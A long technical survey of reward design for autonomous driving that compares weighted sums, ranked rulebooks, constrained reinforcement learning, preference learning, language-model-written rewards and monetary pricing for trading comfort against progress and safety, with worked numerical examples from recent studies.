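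In one test, the researchers gave a planner false input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane. When all collisions had the same rank, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path left more room to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault were ranked as worse than others, it stayed in its lane.

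The crash was unavoidable only because the researchers had capped braking at 3.5 m/s². From 9.5 m/s, the car needs 12.9 metres to stop at that rate, but 5 metres at 9 m/s². The cap was not part of the rulebook, so the car could not exceed it even to obey the rule against collisions.

Ranked rules still need weights when two of them share a rank. Censi and colleagues let designers merge such rules into a weighted sum, and in a lane-change test their choice of weight changed the path. Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups, with human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom.

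Comfort and progress are hard to rank against each other. If comfort ranks higher, the car scores best by never moving, because standing still produces no jerk. If progress ranks higher, any jolt is acceptable if the car arrives a tenth of a second sooner. If they share a rank, the designer still needs a weight to trade one against the other. A ranking settles how comfort compares with safety, but not how many seconds of delay a smoother stop is worth.

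The order of the rules is also a choice. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that includes rules for minimising jerk and acceleration, presents its rankings only as baselines because different situations call for different priorities. It also proposes an algorithm that swaps the ranks of rule groups until the order matches people's judgements of recorded drives as closely as possible.

### A ranking turned back into weights

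Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward number per time step, so some researchers convert a ranking of objectives into weights. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, for example, Abouelazm and colleagues scaled each objective to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied the weight by 0.25 for each step down the ranking.

| Level | Objectives | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| End of the episode | Arrival, collision, leaving the road | 50 |
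| Traffic rules | Speed limits, red lights | 1 |
| First | Progress, risk | 1 |
| Second | Desired speed, lane centre | 0.25 |
| Third | Comfort | 0.0625 |

This is still a weighted sum. Sixteen steps of the worst possible discomfort cancel one step of full progress, and if 0.5 replaced 0.25, four steps would be enough. But the scheme replaces several weights with a single number, which makes the priorities easier to see. It also departs from the rulebooks by placing progress near the top of the priority order. The researchers feared that a car with a low weight on progress would learn to stand still.

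The most useful part is the risk term, which penalises the car for coming too close to others before any collision. The safe distance depends on speed. For a stationary obstacle, it is the distance the car would cover if it accelerated at 6 m/s² for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and then braked at 4 m/s². This is 9.7 metres at 6 m/s and 4.1 metres at 3 m/s.

Adding the risk term to the other levels cut collisions from 35.5% to 19.6% of drives in light traffic, and from 62.7% to 38.8% in dense traffic. But the car also left the road in 7.3% of drives in light traffic and 12.8% in dense traffic, which it had almost never done without the risk term. It may have been steering off the road to avoid other vehicles, and the researchers describe the increase as a necessary trade-off. The experiment is good evidence for adding a risk term, but it doesn't test the hierarchy, because all the versions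 used the same scheme of weights.

### When a centimetre outranks a minute

If a strict order ranks clearance from other vehicles above progress, a car must prefer a gap of 2.01 metres to one of 2.00 metres, even if gaining the extra centimetre takes a minute. The car could gain more clearance by not driving at all. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) raise this objection themselves in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. The problem is worse for a learning agent, because it compares estimates of future reward, and small differences between these are often just noise.

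The network makes a separate prediction for each objective, in the order safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Starting with safety, it discards any action that is worse than another by more than a given tolerance. The remaining actions count as tied, and the network compares them on the next objective.

The researchers tested this in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights and compared it with a policy trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives. They trained three policies for each method and ran each policy three times.

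| Traffic, as a share of the maximum | Weighted sum: success (%) | Tolerance 0.4: success (%) | Tolerance 0.2: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.6 |
| 75% | 51.3 | 58.0 | 67.9 |
| 100% | 43.4 | 45.5 | 63.7 |

In the densest traffic, the share of drives with a collision fell from 53.8% with the weighted sum to 35.3% with the tighter tolerance. That is a large improvement, but the collision rate is still high. The comparison included only one weighting scheme for the sum, so better weights might have narrowed the gap.

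Halving the tolerance raised the success rate by 18 points in the densest traffic, about as much as most of the weight changes in the previous studies lowered it. The researchers did not test values below 0.2, so the results don't show how small the tolerance can be before the car becomes too cautious. Because the algorithm rescales its predictions before comparing them, the tolerance isn't a distance or a deceleration, and a designer can't work out the right value from what passengers or pedestrians need. The study also reports no results for comfort, the objective that could suffer most because it is ranked last.

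A tolerance acts like a weight that is zero for differences smaller than the tolerance and infinite for larger ones. If the tolerance is 10 centimetres, the car will give up 9 centimetres of clearance to save a second, but won't give up 11 centimetres even to save an hour.

### Do rankings need less tuning?

The best evidence that they do comes from robots other than cars. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How (2026) took robots that could already perform a task and corrected their planned movements during the task, using either a ranking or a weighted sum. They did not train on a reward.

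In one simulation, a robot arm had to move a rod between six obstacles along a requested route. Avoiding the obstacles took priority over following the route. The researchers varied the main parameter of each of the two methods over a very wide range.

| Parameter | Ranking: success (%) | Weighted sum: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 75 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 77.5 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
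| 1,000 | 100 | 90 |

The two methods' parameters mean different things, so only the pattern of results is comparable. Both methods could reach 100%, the ranking at every value from 0.1 upwards and the weighted sum only at 1. With larger weights, the arm took detours around the obstacles and followed the requested route less often.

The ranked method adds only as much correction as it needs to reduce the danger at a set rate, and adds none when following the route already reduces the danger fast enough. A fixed weight keeps pushing the arm away from the obstacles even when the arm is safe.

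In a second simulation, a delivery robot attempted 60 trips through a residential town. Avoiding kerbs too high for it ranked first, and staying off lawns ranked second. Jia and How tried 12 settings of the weighted sum on a few trips and ran the best three on all 60. With those three, the robot completed 50 or 51 trips on average and crossed more than 6 metres of lawn per trip. With the ranking, it completed 56 and crossed 2.6 metres. A long trip can pass much more lawn than a short one, so a weight that keeps the priorities in order on one trip may fail on another. Comfort penalties also add up over a drive, so the same argument should apply to cars.

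The robot drove farther as a result, 37 metres per trip instead of about 27. In three of the 180 trips that used the ranking, following the rules led it into a dead end. The researchers also had to stop it from backing away to satisfy the rules, and their method includes an option to discard plans in which the robot stands still. They set separate tolerances for kerbs, lawns and progress. The ranking was less sensitive to its main parameter than the weighted sum was, but it had more parameters.

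### Setting a limit and letting the algorithm find the weight

The third alternative is constrained reinforcement learning. The designer sets a limit on something undesirable, such as two hard-braking events per 100 km, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return that respects it. In the usual method, training maximises

return − λ × (C − d)

where C is the measured rate of hard braking, d is the limit, and λ is a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it goes:

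new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

The number η sets how fast λ changes. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) gives this objective for driving in different notation. If the car brakes hard too often, λ rises and so does the penalty on hard braking. Once the car is within the limit, λ falls and progress regains relative weight. Here is an invented example with d = 2, η = 0.1 and a starting weight of 1.

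| Hard-braking events per 100 km | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | +0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 2.5 |

*Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) applies the method to a racing car, with one limit on how fast the car turns and another on how far it slides sideways. Each limit has its own weight, λ. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the weights, holding one fixed while it changes the other. It adjusts the weights based on average violations over a recent period.

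*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) explains that, in automated driving, a final λ of zero means the limit makes no difference, and a finite nonzero value means the car is right at the limit. If λ keeps growing, the car can't meet the limit at all, which a hand-picked weight would not reveal.

The weight is no longer arbitrary, though the limit d may be. The limit does at least have a unit, and there are ways to set it that have no equivalent for a weight. An engineer can count how often good human drivers brake hard, or ask passengers how much hard braking they will accept.

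The designer also has to define hard braking, which raises the same problems as before. If C counts the time steps in which deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², for example, the limit acts like the flat deductions discussed earlier, and the car can meet it by braking more violently for a shorter time.

An automatic weight also doesn't reach policies that no fixed weight would select. In the earlier example, the fast policy scores 10 for progress and 0 for comfort, the smooth one 0 and 10, and the balanced one 4 and 4. If the comfort score must be at least 4, the balanced policy meets the limit exactly. But the fast policy has the highest weighted sum for any λ below 1, and the smooth one has the highest for any λ above 1, so the algorithm would keep switching between them as λ moved up and down around 1.

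### Averages and single moments

A limit of this kind applies to an average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within its total allowance and still break the rule at particular moments. That is a serious flaw for collisions, but it can be an advantage for comfort, because a car that rarely brakes hard has some allowance left when a child runs into the road. However, the car could still meet the limit if one passenger got all of the hard braking and the next hundred got none.

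The average also depends on the traffic in training. λ no longer adjusts once training ends, so a car that just meets its limit on quiet simulated roads may exceed it in a busy city.

In some methods, a network learns a λ that varies with the situation, high where danger is close and low elsewhere. Others check each action and, if it would break the limit, replace it with the nearest one that doesn't. Both come closer to enforcing a limit at every moment, but they rely on learned estimates that can be wrong.

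In the experiment described earlier, Rothenhäusler and colleagues built the limits into the controls, so they didn't need learned estimates. Their simulated car chooses from 91 combinations of acceleration and steering rate. At every step, the simulator calculates the range of accelerations and steering rates that would keep acceleration and jerk within the comfort limits, and spreads the 91 choices over that range. No jerk then exceeded its limit by more than 0.26%, whereas the worst jerk without limits was 46 times what an aggressive human driver would produce.

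Someone still has to choose the limits. Going from the aggressive profile to the normal one raised the collision rate by more than a third.

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain can outweigh any penalty, so the researchers suggest combining hard limits on what is never acceptable with a reward for driving style within those limits. This works only if the limits allow an emergency stop, because in a real emergency the need to stop should outweigh comfort.

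*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes a toy-car experiment in which two limits sometimes conflict. The car learned by imitating a driver who sometimes braked sharply for pedestrians. With only a limit on acceleration, it stayed within the limit but hit more pedestrians than the driver had, because it couldn't brake hard enough. With a second limit for pedestrian safety, sometimes no action satisfies both. The paper's method ranks pedestrian safety first, so the car may exceed the acceleration limit when it can't satisfy both.

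## Can the weights be learned, priced or left adjustable?

The weights can be learned, priced or left adjustable, but each approach still relies on human judgement. Learned weights depend on whose driving or opinions the algorithm learns from. Prices require an estimate of what people would pay for a smoother ride. Adjustable weights let a passenger choose, but only within a range a designer has set.

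### Working backwards from people's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of driving. It assumes that the demonstrator drives roughly as well as possible by their own standards, so the right weights should give the demonstrated drive a higher return than the alternatives.

Take the two nine-second drives again. The brisk one covers 36 metres and exceeds the acceleration limit in 60 time steps, and the gentle one covers 27 metres and never exceeds it. With 1 point per metre and a deduction of w points per uncomfortable step, the returns are

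brisk: 36 − 60w, gentle: 27

and they are equal when w is 0.15. If a chauffeur chooses the gentle drive, w must be above 0.15, but it could be 0.16 or 16. To find an upper limit, the algorithm needs another situation, in which the same chauffeur accepts some discomfort to save time. Human drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so recordings of their driving say little about how heavily to penalise an emergency stop.

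Another source of evidence is to show people pairs of drives and ask which they prefer. Most methods of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two returns into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B))

Here G_A and G_B are the returns of the two drives. If the returns are equal, half of the people should prefer each drive. If A's return is 3 points higher, about 95% should prefer A.

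Suppose 70% of passengers prefer the gentle drive. Its return must then be 0.85 points higher, which gives w = 0.164. This value depends on the designer's choice of 1 point per metre. If progress earned 0.1 points per metre, the same answers would give w = 0.029, and an uncomfortable step would count as much as 0.29 metres of progress instead of 0.16. The algorithm needs answers about several different pairs of drives to learn both weights.

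Traditionally, these methods learn only the weights, and a person still chooses the terms. Knox and colleagues point out that neural networks can learn the terms too, but they see no way to check a learned reward function without already knowing the right one. Their own tests, such as comparing a crash with staying parked, catch only some mistakes.

### Treating the designer's weights as evidence

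*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the weights a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and should be unsure what the designer wanted in other situations.

Their method assumes that designers tend to write weights that work well in their own tests:

P(written weights, given the intended ones) ∝ e^(β × V)

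V is the average return, scored with the intended weights, of the behaviour that the written weights produce in those tests. The number β is larger for a more competent designer. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to work out which intended weights are plausible, given the written weights it received.

Suppose a designer tests a car only on roads where it never has to brake harder than 3 m/s², and sets a penalty of 1 point for harder braking. A penalty of 0 or 100 points would have led to the same driving in every test. The choice of 1 is therefore no evidence of the right penalty in emergencies, and the car's software should treat all three values as equally likely. The weight on everyday braking did affect the tests, so it is more reliable.

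Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world. The designer's practice maps contained dirt, grass and a target, and the test maps also contained lava, which the designer had not considered. The robot worked out a range of plausible weights and chose the route with the best worst-case result across that range. In the simplest version, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written weights literally could drive through it. In a harder version, the robot could not detect lava directly and had only 50 measurements of each square. The method still helped, but every method did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into familiar terrains.

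The researchers acknowledge that this kind of caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. For a car, one of these might be full braking. If the least favourable weights make an emergency stop look worse than a collision, planning for the worst case could stop the car from braking when it should. The approach is more promising where the car has a familiar, safe alternative.

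The car's software could also learn the weights from the designer's feedback. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a system that looks for the traffic scene in which the designer's next revision would reveal most about the intended weights. The designer sees how the car would drive in that scene and revises the weights.

The simulated task was to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones, and the reward had six weighted terms. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards over four rounds. Some scenes came from the system, some were random, and others were ranked hardest by a simple formula based on distance to obstacles. The system's scenes led to the fewest faults in new situations, as counted by seven tests for problems such as collisions and leaving the road.

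Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. In one, there were only two other vehicles on the road, but the current weights still made the car crash into one of them. In others, the car passed all seven tests but narrowly missed something, and the experts disliked how it drove. With this method, the designer still picks the weights by trial and error, but sees more of the situations in which they fail.

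### Two learned weights in a racing game

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used comparisons to learn driving styles in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well a reward function matches a set of human preferences. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs ranked as the person did − pairs ranked the other way) / (all pairs)

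so it runs from −1 to 1, and a reward function that guesses at random scores about 0.

The car started last in a three-lap race against 19 opponents. Experts watched videos of 79 such races and ranked those driven in the same kind of car from most aggressive to most timid, which produced 118 pairs of races. The algorithm then learned one weight for overtaking and one for the collision penalty, and left the rest of the reward unchanged. It did this six times for each style.

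The researchers compared two ways of fitting the weights. Cross-entropy, the usual method, adjusts them to make the Bradley–Terry probabilities match people's choices. Soft-TAC maximises a smooth version of the alignment coefficient.

| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 to 2.8 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.2 to 1.7 | 0 |
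| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.2 to 4.9 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 to 1.7 |

The weights produced clearly different driving. With Soft-TAC, the aggressive policies attempted more overtakes than the timid ones and finished higher, but also collided and left the track more often. The aggressive policies did not finish significantly higher than policies trained on the default reward, perhaps because they lost as much time in collisions and off the track as they gained. The timid policies collided less than the default ones but finished lower.

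However, the researchers monitored each training run and tested only the policies that best fitted the intended style, such as those with the most collisions for the aggressive style. They applied the same rule to every reward, so the comparison between rewards is fair, but the styles may look more distinct than they would in an ordinary training run.

The timid weights also fit the experts' rankings poorly. Their alignment coefficient was −0.27 in most runs, so they ranked only about 37% of the pairs as the experts had. This is probably in part because the algorithm could not make either weight negative, so it could give overtaking no weight but could not penalise it. The unchanged terms, which include a reward for progress, may also have favoured the more aggressive drives. The collision weight was between 2.2 and 2.5 in five of the six runs and 4.9 in the sixth, with almost the same alignment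 coefficient, so the experts' answers did not determine the weight to within a factor of two.

The fitting method mattered even more in a second task, where the car had to complete a lap alone as fast as possible. The training data were 1,429 pairs of drives, labelled automatically by lap time, and the algorithm learned only the weight on progress. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5 and an average lap time of 277.7 seconds, compared with 7 and 270.7 seconds for Soft-TAC.

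The difference comes from pairs that the reward ranks contrary to their labels. Suppose the reward wrongly gives the slower of two drives a return 5 points higher. Under cross-entropy, the pair's gradient is 99% of its maximum. Under Soft-TAC, it is only about 0.02% of the maximum, because the gradient shrinks when a pair is badly misranked. That helps if the label is a mistake, but if the label reflects something important that the reward leaves out, such as a passenger's fear, Soft-TAC may hide the problem.

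A better match with people's preferences does not guarantee better behaviour. In Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, Muslimani and colleagues learned eight weights from 148 comparisons. The learned rewards had alignment coefficients of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.62 for the game's own reward. Yet policies trained on the game's reward landed on the pad every time, and those trained on the Soft-TAC rewards did so 70% of the time. The comparisons covered only a small sample of possible landings, and a reward function can agree with every comparison and still be hard to learn from.

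The coefficient can also help people who tune weights by hand. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners set the eight weights in Lunar Lander, and six of them saw the coefficient after every change. Their rewards led to a success rate of 63%, compared with 20% for the other five, though the groups were small. Computing the coefficient requires no training, but the people who saw it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

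In these experiments, a person labelled the pairs, but the resulting weights also depended heavily on the fitting method. None of the racing experiments included a learned weight for comfort. A passenger study could use the same procedure, with pairs of rides that differ in jerk, braking and travel time.

### Letting a language model write the reward

A language model can write the whole reward function, including the weights, from a description of the goal. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write one for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

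In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model, which could interpret video, compared the agents in pairs and chose the best. One of the researchers then watched that agent and described its faults, and GPT-4o used the description to write the next ten.

The researchers repeated the whole process ten times. They counted a final agent as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent, has beaten top human players using a reward that experts refined over a long time.

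| Method | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human feedback | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, no human feedback | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The person's comments most affected how many agents stayed within the limits. The video model's preferences matched human judges' preferences 74% of the time, almost as often as the judges agreed with one another (79%), but its choices alone didn't keep the agents from colliding or leaving the track.

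The choice of weights seems to have been a weak point. Most of the reward functions contained similar terms, and 91% penalized jerky driving. When Ma and colleagues adjusted only the weights, they could make almost every function agree closely with the best one on a set of recorded races. They then retuned the weights of two functions that had led to poor agents in the same way and trained new agents. One new agent improved, while the other finished higher than before but collided more.

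These two cases show that two reward functions can agree almost perfectly on recorded driving and still produce different policies. A collision takes up very few time steps, so a disagreement about collisions hardly lowers the overall match. The same could happen with hard braking on the road, which is just as rare. Two cases are too few to show how often retuning fails.

*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to road driving in the CARLA simulator, using several copies of GPT-4o. Some write reward functions, others set how much traffic the car practises in, and another picks the best of five candidates after each stage of training. The table gives the share of successful drives in a task that involves overtaking in dense traffic, with 100 test drives per method.

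| Reward written by | Practice schedule | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | None | 62 |
| Expert | Expert's | 77 |
| Language model, revised five times | None | 70 |
| Language models | Language models' | 93 |

The full system did much better than the expert's reward, but it also changed the practice schedule to start with easy traffic. Without a schedule, the language model's reward beat the expert's by 8 points, which could easily be chance with 100 drives each. Adding a schedule to the expert's reward gained 15 points. Much of the full system's advantage may therefore come from the schedule.

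Peng and colleagues judge their policies by success, collisions and timeouts, so they would not detect a poor comfort weight from GPT-4o unless the car also crashed or ran out of time. Newer models may write better reward functions, but a description such as "drive comfortably" still would not specify how many seconds a passenger would give up for a smoother stop. The model has to estimate that number from its training data, and someone still has to check the estimate with passengers.

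### Putting a price on a hard stop

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The terms would then share a unit, so the designer could add them up without weights. For outcomes without a market price, they propose asking what people would be willing to pay. The reward for a drive would be its expected net benefit to everyone affected, including people outside the car.

Governments already put a price on the risk of death. They use the value of a statistical life, which measures how much a small reduction in that risk, shared by many people, is worth. The US Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million in 2020. At that figure, a safety measure that lowers the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million people is worth $11.6 million, or $11.60 per person.

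Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its sensors detect something that might be a pedestrian. If it is one and the car does not brake, the car will hit them, and suppose one such collision in five is fatal. Counting only deaths, the expected loss from a collision is

0.2 × $11.6 million = $2.32 million

An emergency stop prevents that loss, but it delays and frightens the passenger. Stopping at 9 m/s² and accelerating again at 2 m/s² takes about 4.6 seconds longer than driving on. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the delay costs 2.5 cents. The price of the fright is unknown, so the table includes three possible values.

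| Price of the fright | Braking is worthwhile if the chance of a collision is above |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| $10 | 1 in 230,000 |
| $100 | 1 in 23,000 |

Whatever price is put on braking, the car should brake for any danger that a person would take seriously. Chae and colleagues' reward for pedestrian braking sets a very different standard, favouring a firm stop only when the chance of a crash is above roughly 4%. Under the assumptions used here, that is equivalent to pricing one firm stop at about $93,000.

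The low thresholds also show that the calculation leaves out the risk of rear-end collisions. A car that brakes fully for every shadow with a one-in-a-million chance of being a hazard will stop constantly, and other cars will run into it from behind. The price of a hard stop has to include that risk, which depends on the traffic and may well add more to the price than the fright does.

In everyday driving, the price of discomfort matters much more than the value of a statistical life. A car that brakes from 15 m/s at 3 m/s² can start braking later than one that brakes at 2 m/s², and it reaches the same stopping point 1.25 seconds sooner. At $20 an hour, that time is worth 0.7 cents. The car should brake gently if passengers would pay more than that to avoid the firmer stop, and firmly if they would pay less. The value of a statistical life doesn't affect this choice, because both stops are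 safe.

The comfort experiments described earlier mostly asked passengers for ratings, and a rating of "acceptable" does not convert into cents. An experiment could instead offer passengers a choice between two rides. Suppose a trip has ten stops, and the smoother ride costs 20 cents more and takes 12.5 seconds longer. The extra time is worth about 7 cents, so a passenger who chooses the smoother ride gives up 27 cents. If half of the passengers choose it, a typical passenger values each gentler stop at about 2.7 cents.

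Setting such a price would still involve judgement. Richer passengers can pay more for comfort, and often someone other than the person enjoying the smooth ride bears the risk of a late stop. Someone also has to decide whose willingness to pay counts, and whether a price from one city applies in another.

Realistic prices also bring back the problem that a very large crash penalty can teach a car to stay parked. If a completed trip is worth $10, a fatal collision priced at $11.6 million cancels the reward from 1.16 million trips. The prices may describe the right goal, but the designer would need another way to get the car through early training.

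### Setting the weights after training

Distelzweig and colleagues used reward conditioning to build an adjustable policy, giving it randomly drawn reward weights as an input during training. The designer does not have to choose one set of weights beforehand, and an operator can change the car's driving style later by changing the input.

Apple's GIGAFLOW applied this method to driving at large scale in 2025. It scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, according to a comparison by Sisask and colleagues. Their own policies, which used a similar reward and also received random weights, scored no higher than 30, but they had about a tenth as many parameters and had never trained on CARLA's maps.

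In the Tartu study, a car loses points equal to its comfort weight, a number between 0 and 0.01, for every 0.1-second step in which it accelerates, brakes or corners at more than 3 m/s². A car with the highest comfort weight loses about 0.38 points when it stops from 15 m/s at 4 m/s², the hardest braking the policy can choose. If it crashes at 15 m/s, it loses 2.5 points multiplied by its collision weight, a random number between 0 and 1.

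Because the two weights are independent, some cars get a combination that no designer would choose. A car with the highest comfort weight and a collision weight below 0.15 loses more points for the hard stop than for the crash. Across all combinations, about 7.5% of cars at that speed are penalized more for the stop than for the crash. Such cars can help in training by teaching the others to deal with reckless drivers, but an operator must never select those settings for a real passenger.

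Sisask and colleagues checked whether different weights led to different behaviour during the last tenth of training. Cars with low collision weights crashed more, especially when both cars in a pair had low weights. Pairs in which both weights were below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Each car was also assigned a position in its lane, up to 30 centimetres to either side of the centre. Most cars drove close to this position, but those assigned positions furthest to the right did not, possibly because they didn't have enough room.

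The researchers did not report the same check for the comfort weight. The best evidence that a comfort setting works is still the 2026 benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, but their "cautious" setting gave a rougher ride despite its higher comfort weight. A passenger who turned up a comfort dial might therefore not get a smoother ride unless the manufacturer had tested the whole combination of weights.

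For their benchmark tests, Sisask and colleagues set the weights to the highest values used in training. This fixed the ratio between comfort and collisions at 0.01 to 1, so the designer who chose the training ranges had already decided how the two would be weighed against each other.

### A dial for the passenger

Multi-objective reinforcement learning also lets designers set the trade-off after training. In one version, the agent learns several policies and keeps a separate prediction for each term of the reward. For the two nine-second drives, it would store 36 metres and 60 uncomfortable steps for the brisk policy, and 27 metres and no uncomfortable steps for the gentle one. Given a comfort weight, the agent can then calculate both returns with no further training, and it picks the brisk policy if the weight is below 0.15 and the gentle one if it is above.

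A refinement called generalised policy improvement makes this choice at every time step. It computes a weighted sum of each stored policy's predictions for each possible action, then takes the action with the highest total. Knox and colleagues think this suits costs that change, such as petrol or electricity prices. The method still relies on a weighted sum, so the designer's choice of terms matters as much as before.

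The personalised-driving study by Surmann and colleagues combines the two ideas in one network, which receives the weights on comfort, speed, aggressiveness and efficiency as an input. But these four terms are added to a larger reward with many fixed weights, so the designer, not the passenger, decides how much the preferences count relative to staying in the lane or avoiding a collision.

Some of those weights, such as the penalty for collisions, should stay fixed. Passengers have no experience from which to judge a collision weight, and pedestrians would bear much of the risk. Comfort weights can be adjustable because passengers can judge whether a ride is too rough and mostly bear the consequences themselves. Even a comfort setting needs a limit, since an extreme value could delay an emergency stop.

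Within such limits, passengers have better evidence than the designer because they can feel the ride and change the setting. They would need to know the tradeoff, for example that the smoother setting adds 40 seconds to the trip. If the car recorded their choices with their consent, the designer could learn how much time people give up for a smoother ride, which they need to know to weight discomfort against travel time.
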